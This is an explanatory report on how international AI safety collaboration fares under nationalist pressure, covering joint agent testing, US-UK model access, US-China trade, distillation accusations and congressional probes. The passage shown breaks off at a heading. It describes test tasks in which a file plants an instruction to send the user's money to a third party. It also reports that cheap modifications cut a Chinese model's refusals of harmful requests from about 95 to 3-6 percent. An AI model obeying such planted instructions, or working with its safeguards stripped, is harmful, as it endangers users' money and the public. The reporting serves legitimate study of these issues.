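# How AI safety collaboration across borders holds up under nationalist political pressure

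## What cross-border AI safety collaboration is, and how politics can disrupt it

Cross-border AI safety collaboration means that people or organizations in different countries work together on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), through joint research, shared testing, information exchange or regular contact between experts. AI companies, government testing bodies, universities and former officials take part. Most of the government work began after November 2023, when Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Politicians have since obstructed or redirected parts of that work.

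An exercise from 2025 illustrates the routine work of collaboration. The Network, a group of government testing bodies founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, wanted better ways to test AI agents, which are systems that plan a task and use software tools to carry it out. The nine participants were Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) led one on cybersecurity.

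For the fraud and leakage strand, the participants adapted existing English test tasks and translated them into eight languages, including Farsi and Telugu. Kenya also wrote ten new fraud tasks. In some tasks, an agent had to do something harmless, such as read a file, but the file contained a planted instruction to send the user's money to a third party. The agent failed if it followed any part of that instruction or refused the harmless task. Singapore ran the tests on two models, two other models graded the results, and human annotators checked the grades. The participants wanted to learn about the problems of testing agents across languages, such as deciding which parts of a tool's code to leave untranslated. They had little interest in the scores, and their report calls the models only A, B, C and D.

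### The forms of collaboration

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses "collaboration" only for parties who jointly pursue a shared goal, and "coordination" for parties who endorse a common aim but act separately. The agent exercise was collaboration in this sense. Shared company commitments are closer to coordination, but they are relevant here because they face the same political pressures.

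In joint research, people, data and unpublished ideas cross borders. China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, by Bucknall and colleagues' count of co-authored papers. Either author, a university or a funder can stop this work, and so can a government that uses an export control (a legal limit on giving goods, software or technology to foreigners) or a sanctions list.

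To test a model before release, a foreign body needs the developer to give it access, and it reports its findings back to the developer. UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way, but it depends on goodwill because it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The UK government can therefore do little if a developer refuses access, or if the developer's own government pressures it to refuse.

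Shared test methods are harder to disrupt. They consist of software, task sets and written guidance. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) named research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of more countries as its first areas of work in its mission statement. Its pilot exercise used evaluation software from two members, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. A member that leaves takes its staff and future results with it, but it cannot easily withdraw code and guidance that others already use.

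Shared company commitments involve almost no exchange across borders beyond the text itself. At the Seoul summit of May 2024, developers from several countries promised to publish frameworks for identifying and managing severe risks from their models. The promises are voluntary, and each company can drop its own promise.

An expert dialogue, often called track two, is a meeting of researchers or former officials who do not speak for their governments. Participants bring opinions and draft texts, and sometimes agree on a document. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held twelve rounds of talks on AI and security since October 2019. Two private foundations pay for the talks, according to Yaqi Li's 2026 China Focus essay, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. Governments therefore cannot cut the talks' funding,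 but they can still refuse visas or make attendance harmful to a participant's career. The foundations can also lose interest.

A government incident channel is a line on which one state warns another of a dangerous event involving AI. The United States and China agreed to set one up in September 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The channel only needs to carry notifications. But Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said it first requires rules in each country that oblige companies to report serious incidents to their own government, an agreed threshold for telling the other side, and probably some technical staff. Either government can also make the channel ineffective by not using it.

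Agreements often mix these forms. For example, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership in October 2026. It covers information on the risks of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), good practice in evaluation, coordinated evaluations and possible staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Political trouble could stop the staff exchanges without affecting the rest.

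### How domestic politics reaches the work

There are six main routes.

1. A government can issue a legal order, as when the United States blocked the developer Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, an episode that Bloomberg's reporters recalled in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.
2. Officials can make an informal request, as the White House did when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until an American review, according to the Politico story relayed in CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*.
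3. A ministry, university or professional body can withdraw funds or recognition, so that the work no longer pays or no longer counts towards a promotion.
4. A government can keep a body and change its mandate: CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced in May 2026 that it had renegotiated its testing agreements with companies to reflect new directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan.
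5. Politicians can accuse participants in public of being disloyal, naive or directed from abroad, which makes a collaboration costly whatever the quality of its work; this is delegitimisation.
6. Participants who expect trouble can withdraw before anyone tells them to, as some Chinese research groups have done with American partners, according to the Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*.

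Some of these routes leave much more evidence than others. A legal order has a text and a date. The public learned of the White House request only because two people, one of them a senior official, talked to a reporter. When a scientist decides not to write to a colleague in Shanghai, the only trace may be a dip in co-authorship figures some years later. Any count of formal bans will therefore understate the pressure, by an amount that is hard to estimate.

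### Five outcomes

Resilience is the degree to which a collaboration keeps doing its substantive work under political pressure, or resumes it afterwards. Five outcomes represent different degrees of resilience.

The work may continue almost unchanged, as the Brookings–Tsinghua talks have. They have outlasted two changes of American president, and the two institutions updated their joint glossary of AI terms as recently as January 2026. The work may also continue in altered form. The Network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes how the Network's members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance on best practice.

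A collaboration may also continue without a member. The United States helped found the Network, but it does not appear among the nine participants in the agent exercise.

Sometimes the work stops and later resumes, though the resumption may not last. Britain regained access to new American models 17 days after news broke that the White House had asked developers not to share them. The Telegraph disclosed Washington's reversal, which Reuters then reported in The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, was confident that testing would go ahead, but he conceded that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how permanent any outcome is, in an interview quoted in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

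Finally, the work may end, though it is hard to date when it does. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024 and planned further talks. In 2026, Li saw no official framework between the two countries and thought one might not come under the Trump administration. Then in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a new dialogue.

A surviving name and annual meeting are weak evidence that a collaboration has held up. UK AISI still listed the United States as a member of the Network in July 2026, so the membership list shows ten members, while the agent exercise had nine participants. Nor does a name change show that the work has stopped, since the Network finished its guidance after dropping the word "safety" from its name. Better evidence would be that models, data or people still cross the border, and that the partners produce something none of them could have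 made alone.

Collaboration can stop for reasons other than nationalism. American absence from one exercise could equally reflect a political decision or a shortage of staff. Declines in scientific collaboration more generally can also have several causes. Papers with both American and Chinese authors fell from about 55,000 in 2017 to about 45,000 in 2022, while American work with the European Union grew. The Quincy Institute's paper reasonably takes this contrast as a sign of decoupling aimed at China. But it also reports that the share of Chinese publications with any foreign co-author fell from over 35 percent in 2000 to under 18 percent in 2023 as China's own research capacity grew. Chinese scientists probably no longer needed some of the collaboration that was lost.

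### Timeline, 2023–2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | The Bletchley summit calls for international cooperation on AI risks | Bucknall and colleagues |
| May 2024 | American and Chinese officials hold talks on AI in Geneva | Bucknall and colleagues |
| May 2024 | Governments at the Seoul summit state their intent to cooperate on AI safety science | International Network of AI Safety Institutes |
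| 21 November 2024 | Ten members launch the Network in San Francisco | International Network of AI Safety Institutes |
| November 2024 | The United States and China agree that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons | Bucknall and colleagues |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes the Biden administration's executive order on AI | China Focus |
| February 2025 | The United States and Britain decline to sign the Paris summit declaration | China Focus |
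| June 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI | China Focus |
| December 2025 | The Network drops "safety" from its name | China Focus |
| 10 March 2026 | Researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum meet Chinese scholars at Fudan University | China Focus |
| July 2026 | The Network completes its first best-practice guidance | AI Security Institute |
| 24 September 2026 | Politico reports the White House request on British testing | CNA |
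| 25 September 2026 | The White House announces a US–China AI dialogue and incident channel | Khaleej Times |
| 11 October 2026 | The Telegraph reports that Washington has reversed the request | The Business Times |
| 13 October 2026 | Britain and Canada renew their AI security partnership | Cabinet Office |

### The basic disagreement

The case for cooperation starts with dangers that no country can contain alone. A misaligned system is one that pursues aims its makers did not intend. If a company in San Francisco builds one, it is a risk to users in Shanghai too, as Li observes, and the reverse is also true. Rivals have cooperated for similar reasons before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent nuclear weapons from being detonated without authorisation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because both sides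 gained from fewer accidents and the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

Advocates of restriction can accept the first condition but doubt that AI meets the second. Joint safety work might improve a rival's models, expose secrets or give a hostile partner an opening for sabotage. The worry extends beyond rivals. CAISI says that developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards so that its evaluators can see what the models can do. A foreign tester with the same access would hold models more dangerous than those on sale, and a break-in at its offices would put other countries at risk too. The White House gave a similar reason for its request on British testing, saying it wanted to be sure that American systems were secure before partners received them. The request came after AI agents had broken into several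 real computer systems.

Another concern is that participants could use collaboration to gain influence. States and companies have long shaped international standards to favour themselves, and a shared test method can become a standard. Li, who favours cooperation, acknowledges that some of the Chinese bodies involved have direct government ties, and that Western researchers have practical reasons to ask whether a co-author's view is independent.

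Much of the dispute is about what crosses the border, how secure the recipient is, and how large a lead the sender has to lose. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, told a panel that America is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks. Similarly, in November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the same speech, he warned against illusions about their differences.

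## Business ties between American and Chinese AI companies

American and Chinese AI companies do a lot of business with each other, often through intermediaries. American firms have sold chips and training data to China, and some American products run on models that Chinese firms release for anyone to download. People who earn or save money this way benefit from calm relations between the two countries, so they might also defend joint safety work. So far they have mostly defended the trade, leaving others to defend the safety work.

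### Why trade might protect an agreement

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game. A political leader bargains with foreign governments at one table and with legislators, agencies, interest groups and voters at another. The people at the domestic table must ratify whatever the leader agrees abroad. Putnam uses "ratify" broadly, to cover a trade union's decision to go along with an austerity programme as well as a Senate vote. The idea can also apply to Beijing, because ratification does not require a democracy. One of Putnam's examples is the Japanese military's role in approving a naval treaty in 1930.

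A government's win-set is the set of agreements that would gain the necessary majority at home. The people voting compare an agreement only with having no agreement. Two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap. A government that signs something outside its own win-set will break its promise even if it meant to keep it, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. For example, American negotiators once agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to ratify the change. Putnam thought the American separation of powers made such failures more likely and foreign partners more wary.

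Trade affects the win-set, the range of agreements that could be ratified at home, by changing what people would lose without an agreement. People who would lose little are hard to win over, so Putnam expected self-sufficient countries such as the United States to make fewer agreements. A firm with customers or suppliers in the other country would lose something. Its interest is also concentrated, and Putnam expected the groups with the most at stake to have special influence over ratification.

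A government may even find allies inside the country it is negotiating with. At the 1978 Bonn summit, Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to free domestic oil prices. Each policy already had supporters at home who were too weak to win alone, and the international agreement gave them enough help to succeed.

Putnam claimed that interdependence creates more opportunities to rearrange domestic coalitions, not that trade guarantees cooperation. He also described an opposing effect, in which public controversy over an issue attracts groups who worry less about the consequences of failure, and the win-set shrinks. He thought this had happened to the Panama Canal treaty, and he gave this effect as one reason diplomats value secrecy.

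### A worked example with invented figures

In this example, which uses invented figures, a government has agreed with a rival to let companies trade more freely, and the agreement needs a majority among 100 legislators. Thirty will always vote for it and 30 will always vote against it. The other 40 weigh the benefit to firms in their districts against the political damage of being called soft on the rival. For simplicity, the benefit is 1 point for the first of these 40 legislators, 2 for the second and so on up to 40, while the damage is the same for all of them. Each votes for the agreement if the benefit is greater than the damage.

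At a cost of 10 points, the 30 waverers with benefits from 11 to 40 vote in favour. With the 30 certain supporters, that makes 60 votes. For any whole-number cost c from 0 to 40, the total in favour is 30 + (40 − c), or 70 − c. A majority is 51, so the agreement passes when c is 19 or lower.

| Cost of being called soft | Waverers in favour | Total in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 60 | Passes |
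| 19 | 21 | 51 | Passes with no votes to spare |
| 20 | 20 | 50 | Fails |
| 25 | 15 | 45 | Fails |

The local firms gain as much in the last row as in the first. Opponents have made it politically riskier to vote for trade without persuading anyone that trade is bad for the district.

Supporters could respond by increasing the benefits. If the political penalty for voting yes is 25, another six points of benefit for every waverer would bring the total back to 51. The example treats benefit and penalty as independent, but in practice they often are not. If a legislator's largest local employer depends on Chinese technology, her opponents can cite the employer as proof that she is soft on China, so the same firm that gives her a reason to vote yes also increases the penalty for doing so.

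### Ties as a means of coercion

A different objection is that trade also gives governments ways to coerce each other. Liberal scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had expected global networks to make countries depend on each other, so that coercion would hurt both sides. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, replied that large networks tend to be lopsided, with most participants connecting through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can use it against everyone else. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, summarises the result as a bargaining advantage from an actor's position in a network.

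Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can use a network hub. It can collect information from what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut an adversary off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Either one requires jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that let the state give the hub orders, which size and wealth don't guarantee. The United States and its allies could do both with the messaging system that banks use for international transfers. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States could make internet companies hand over information but had no institutions for making them disconnect other countries.

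The argument applies differently to different AI products. Advanced chips are a good chokepoint because few companies design them and the US Commerce Department can restrict their export. When customers reach a model over the internet, its developer can see their requests and close their accounts. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither once someone has downloaded it, because anyone who has the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, can run it privately.

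Both governments have tried to extend their control. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced an interim rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips remotely through data centres abroad, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) noted in July that Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Such restrictions would affect future models much more than those already downloaded.

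Putnam's argument and Farrell and Newman's can both be true, since Putnam's is about the people who will object when a government cuts a tie and Farrell and Newman's is about what the government gains by cutting it. Growing trade should therefore produce more defenders of good relations, but it should also give politicians more leverage and more temptation to use it. The history of one Chinese developer gives some idea of which effect has mattered more.

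### The Seoul commitments and Zhipu

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Zhipu, a Beijing developer that now also calls itself Z.AI, signed alongside Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each company promised to produce a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, defining the level at which a risk would become intolerable and explaining how the company would keep below it. The signatories also endorsed the general aim of sharing information, but the text did not oblige them to share particular test results or methods with each other.

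In January 2025, a month before that deadline, the Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, saying that the company's AI research helped to modernise the Chinese military. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis.

A supplier needs a licence to provide a company on the Entity List with goods, software or technology covered by American export rules. Published research falls outside the rules, so an employee of an American developer can read Zhipu's papers or discuss them at a conference. But the developer's lawyers would probably want a licence before it sent Zhipu an unpublished method for testing whether a model can attack computer networks. The most useful safety exchanges between developers often involve unpublished work of this kind.

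The listing did not stop Zhipu from improving its models. In June 2026 it released GLM 5.2, which performed within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the price, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. Export controls may still have slowed Zhipu, since nobody knows what it would have built without them. But a contributor to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, thinks Chinese open-weight models have exposed the limits of a strategy based on chokepoints, because the spread of models is much harder to contain than physical supply chains.

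Later evidence makes the American caution easier to understand. In September 2026, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools without human help. The developer rated it comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released. The House Homeland Security Committee recounted both findings in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China and attached an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyber force.

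The model initially refused about 95 percent of harmful requests, but only 3 to 6 percent after modifications that cost an estimated $4,400, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Safeguards that are harder to remove would benefit developers everywhere, so they look like a natural subject for joint research. But American officials have good reason to distrust Zhipu as a partner in this work. Researchers developing such safeguards have to study how to defeat them and what an unprotected model can do, and Zhipu could use that knowledge to improve the same cyber capabilities.

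### Access to American models and the distillation dispute

Anthropic restricted its Chinese customers without a government order. It already refused to serve users in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that were more than half owned by firms based in China or other unsupported countries. The two main reasons it gave were that Chinese law could compel such companies to share data with the authorities, and that they could use its model, Claude, to develop their own AI. The American government's temporary order of 2026 was broader, keeping Anthropic's latest models from all foreign nationals.

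Anthropic gave up its Chinese customers, although the simple argument about trade predicts that a company would lobby to keep its customers in a rival country. It did so partly because a customer can train a competing model on Claude's answers, whereas a chip buyer can't make another chip by using the one it bought. Trade probably creates fewer defenders of openness when sellers fear that their customers are becoming competitors.

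That fear became an official accusation in September 2026, when NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had been copying capabilities from American models since at least late 2024. The technique is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research method, but they object to its scale and to companies breaking American developers' terms of use to obtain the outputs.

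According to the agencies, the Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. They also sent requests through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations", which hid the requests' origin. The companies collected billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The agencies think the Chinese government was likely aware of this. They consider distillation the core of the companies' strategy, and DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of obtaining the data.

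The advisory is specific about companies, models and methods, but it mostly gives the agencies' conclusions without the supporting records. At least one passage is also hard to reconcile with known dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek used American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. They include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September. DeepSeek had released R1 early that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models. This possible mistake does not refute the general accusation, but it is a reason to be careful with the details.

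The proposed defences against copying could also affect safety research. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists activity around the clock and new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum usage as suspicious signs. A researcher running a large set of safety tests could easily produce the same pattern. The agencies suggest that developers make their answers less useful to suspected distillers, or quietly send them to a weaker model. A foreign safety researcher mistaken for a distiller would then unknowingly publish results about a model that ordinary customers never use. Developers could avoid this by registering trusted testers, but only if they trusted Chinese laboratories enough to register them.

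The agencies want American developers, cloud providers and allied governments to share more information about the accounts and networks they have seen, to catch Chinese companies. This is useful security work across borders, but it gives American developers another reason to treat Chinese developers as a common threat.

### Have the developers published safety work together?

No American and Chinese frontier developers appear to have published a joint safety study or a joint test of each other's models. The closest they have come is the Seoul commitments, which involve no shared research. A long academic survey may well list employees of both an American and a Chinese developer among dozens of authors, but this would not mean the companies had worked together. Researchers at American and Chinese universities do write papers together, as the counts by Bucknall and colleagues reflect, so the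 gap is specific to the companies.

American and Chinese AI companies do not seem to have had a flourishing partnership even before the US added Zhipu to its Entity List in January 2025, so there was none for politics to destroy. Commercial rivalry may be one reason, but it cannot be the only one, because OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete directly, tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour in 2025 and published the results, including the failures they found. For Anthropic to do the same with Zhipu, it would have to grant access that its own rules forbid, and export lawyers would have to review every unpublished method it shared with Zhipu.

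Open weights provide a partial substitute. NIST could test Zhipu's model because anyone could download it. Open weights also let independent researchers discover that some Chinese models write less secure code when a request mentions a politically sensitive subject, a result Bot Mutiny reports from the committees' evidence. This testing needs no agreement between governments, so it can continue through almost any dispute. But Chinese researchers cannot test the leading American models this way, because American developers keep the weights secret. And outside testers who find a fault in a Chinese model may not learn what in its training caused it or be able to get the developer to fix it.

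### The congressional investigation

In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China began to investigate American companies that build on Chinese models. They sent letters to Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, and to the holiday rental company Airbnb, and later examined the delivery company DoorDash. The investigation did not concern safety research, but it shows what can happen to companies that have ties to Chinese AI and how far they will go to defend those ties.

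When he announced the investigation, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the Select Committee, said that the two companies' decision to build on "Chinese Communist AI models" threatened critical infrastructure. He added that Chinese developers could hand data they collected from Airbnb and Anysphere to the Chinese government, according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*.

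The report that followed on 20 November was more careful. Airbnb told investigators that it ran its customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and the committees accepted that this greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb and DoorDash had no contracts with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing. In their main findings, the committees did not accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law.

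The committees nevertheless had considerable evidence that American companies use Chinese models widely:

- Airbnb's Chinese-based assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts each day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.
- DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs.
- Anysphere had built Composer 2, its main coding model, on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, which the public learned only after an independent developer identified it.
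- Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from the leading open-model library over the previous year.

The committees also cited OpenRouter, a service that directs customers' requests to different models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60 percent of OpenRouter's American traffic went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warn that such figures may understate the use of Chinese models, because companies can run them privately. The figures could also overstate the Chinese share of the whole market, because companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic do not appear in OpenRouter's records. Download counts are also imperfect, because many people download a model and never use it in a product.

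The chairmen base their security argument on a comparison with Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecommunications equipment makers. A House committee warned about them in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later paid for a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think AI could be worse, since a company can copy a model, rename it and put it inside another product, and few people will then know where it came from. They also expect dependence to become expensive. Some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences.

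DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, and that only one, which it had built into a larger system, might take as long as six months. That is a much weaker dependence than having thousands of radio masts to dismantle, although the comparison has some force, particularly for software hidden inside other software.

The committees' most alarming examples have little to do with these three companies. One is the ability of Zhipu's model to build cyberattacks, and the other is a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in which an attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. Both are serious, but a rule for American businesses would do little to stop criminals, who can download these models whether or not Airbnb uses Qwen to answer its customers. The evidence about insecure code is more relevant, because a company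 that programs with such a model could introduce weaknesses into its own products without noticing.

The most restrictive of the report's 12 recommendations would exclude Chinese models from federal systems, from work on federal contracts and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. These would extend an order made public in October banning DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies. The committees also want to bar organisations from spending federal cybersecurity grants on Chinese models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Other recommendations would make companies' use of AI easier to trace, through a standard for recording where a model comes from and a "bill of materials" that lists the AI components in a product. The committees also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically.

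The committees' most ambitious proposal is a national programme to develop American open-weight models. The government would provide computing power and shared testing facilities, federal agencies would be early customers, and participants would get lawful access to leading American models for training. This would let American developers distil those models legally, while the same report condemns Chinese companies for unauthorised distillation. The two positions are consistent if the objection is to the lack of consent, but OpenAI and Anthropic would still have to agree to help their domestic competitors.

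Uren supports the programme and is unimpressed by much of the security case. He finds the account of the risks "a bit handwavy", because the committees warn of faults that ordinary tests might miss, and AI from any country could have such faults. He was reassured that DoorDash treated the models' outputs as untrusted and checked the model files for tampering. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* had argued against broad bans on the grounds that they reduce the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. On the other side, Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, told Smalley (2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*) that companies would always ignore security for a lower price.

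Airbnb declined to comment to CNBC, while Cursor, its owner SpaceX and DoorDash did not respond, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. Airbnb, Cursor and DoorDash told the committees that they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Cursor added that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". Political pressure may not be the only reason. SpaceX bought Cursor's developer, Anysphere, in August 2026 and develops its own Grok models with Cursor, so it has a commercial interest in replacing Kimi.

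Putnam's argument implies that companies with so much Chinese technology in their products should resist more. They probably resist less because they want cheap, adaptable models and do not much care whether these come from China. They can switch at moderate cost, so losing access does not worry them enough to start a public fight. Free downloads also involve no contract, no sales team and no Chinese partner who might ask them for help. Companies can therefore use a great deal of Chinese AI and have very little reason to defend relations with China.

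The wider industry does have some influence. In the same week as the report, Reuters revealed in *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk* that the Trump administration was considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Officials hoped to discourage the practice without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. An administration that softens a policy because of objections from its own companies and a foreign government is bargaining at both of Putnam's tables. The companies gained more freedom to use Chinese products, but this does not help anyone who wants to test those products together with their makers.

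### What chip sellers defend

Chip companies should be the best defenders of ties with China, because they earn money there and a customer cannot copy a chip by using it. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, has tried to defend those ties. In April 2025 the American government began to require a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied against the restriction and met Trump. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. Later that year the company opposed the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to make chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones, and Congress left it out of the annual defence bill. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the American government.

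These decisions suggest that a company with a large, concentrated interest can help loosen a restriction even when being called soft on China is politically damaging. They do not prove that Nvidia determines policy, because they had several causes, including the government's wish for revenue and a calmer trade relationship.

Huang's argument does not depend on trusting China, however. He has said that Chinese developers should build on American hardware because otherwise they will turn to Huawei and make its chips better. This presents Chinese dependence as an American advantage, which is closer to Farrell and Newman than to the hope that trade brings friendship. A politician can agree with this argument and still regard a joint laboratory with Chinese researchers as dangerous.

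Nvidia has also defended open-weight models, which give people more reasons to buy chips. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and officials and members of Congress considered proposals to ban or severely limit models like it. Silicon Valley overwhelmingly opposed the proposals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI*. On 27 July technology companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, arguing that the United States needs a strong open ecosystem to spread AI through its economy and encourage competition. The letter never mentions China, as a commentary by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) points out. Huang was more direct, telling Axios that "open-source models that are excellent should be used."

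Leaving China out was probably good tactics, because it let the signatories defend open models without giving opponents an easy way to call them soft. But nobody can defend joint safety work with Chinese researchers without mentioning China. Anyone who defends it faces the full political backlash, and such work is much less profitable than selling chips.

Suppose the invented legislature from earlier votes on a second agreement, which covers only shared safety testing and benefits local firms a tenth as much as the trade agreement. The waverers' benefits now run from 0.1 to 4 points. If the harm from being called soft is 2 points, only the 20 waverers with benefits above 2 vote in favour, and the agreement fails with 50 votes. With the same harm, the trade agreement would get 68 votes. A level of suspicion that hardly affects commerce would therefore be enough to end the safety work.

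Chip sellers could have an indirect reason to care about AI safety. A serious accident with a Chinese or American model might lead governments to tighten controls on chips, so a seller should be willing to pay something to prevent one. But the benefit would be uncertain and shared with every other seller, so each company has a reason to leave the effort to others. The lobbying described here concerned licences, sales and open models, and there is little sign that chip companies have put comparable effort into shared testing with China.

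Negotiators could try to win support for safety testing by combining it with trade in one agreement, as the governments at Bonn did with growth and oil prices. In the invented legislature, the combined benefits would be a tenth larger than those of trade alone. If the penalty for supporting an agreement were 20 points, the package would get 52 votes, trade alone would get 50, and safety testing alone would get only the 30 certain supporters. If the penalty were 25 points, the package would get 48 votes and both parts would fail. A small technical exchange would have survived by itself if it attracted so little attention that its supporters lost less than 2 points.

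## British testing of American models in 2026

UK AISI's testing of American models is a small technical exchange with little commercial value of its own. Because it is between close allies, it should be easier to defend than joint work with China. It still ran into trouble twice in 2026, first over the June order that kept Anthropic's newest models from foreigners, and then over the reported White House request in September that developers withhold new models from British testers until after an American review.

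### How Britain got early access

The arrangement goes back to the Bletchley summit of November 2023, which produced a joint agreement on testing frontier models before and after release, according to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2023), a website that republishes parliamentary records. In April 2024 the British and American institutes formed their own partnership. They planned at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model, considered exchanging staff, and promised to share information as far as national laws and their contracts allowed, according to a later statement on Parallel Parliament (2024). The legal limit on sharing later mattered because it includes export controls.

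Britain added an agreement with Anthropic in February 2025. It belonged to the government's new Sovereign AI unit and covered AI's economic opportunities and responsible development, according to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*. None of these agreements let Britain demand a model. Asked in Parliament that July about possible statutory powers for UK AISI, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

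Britain gained early warning in return for its testers' time. UK AISI tested Anthropic's first Mythos model in April 2026 and found it substantially more capable at cyberattacks than other models. The UK government told British companies about this finding in its *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), the week after Anthropic announced the model.

The developers benefited from having skilled attackers look for faults while there was still time to fix them. They could also cite the tests when someone questioned a model's safety, as Anthropic soon had reason to do. American agencies benefited less directly. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that evaluators in the United States use Britain's Inspect software.

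### The order of 12 June

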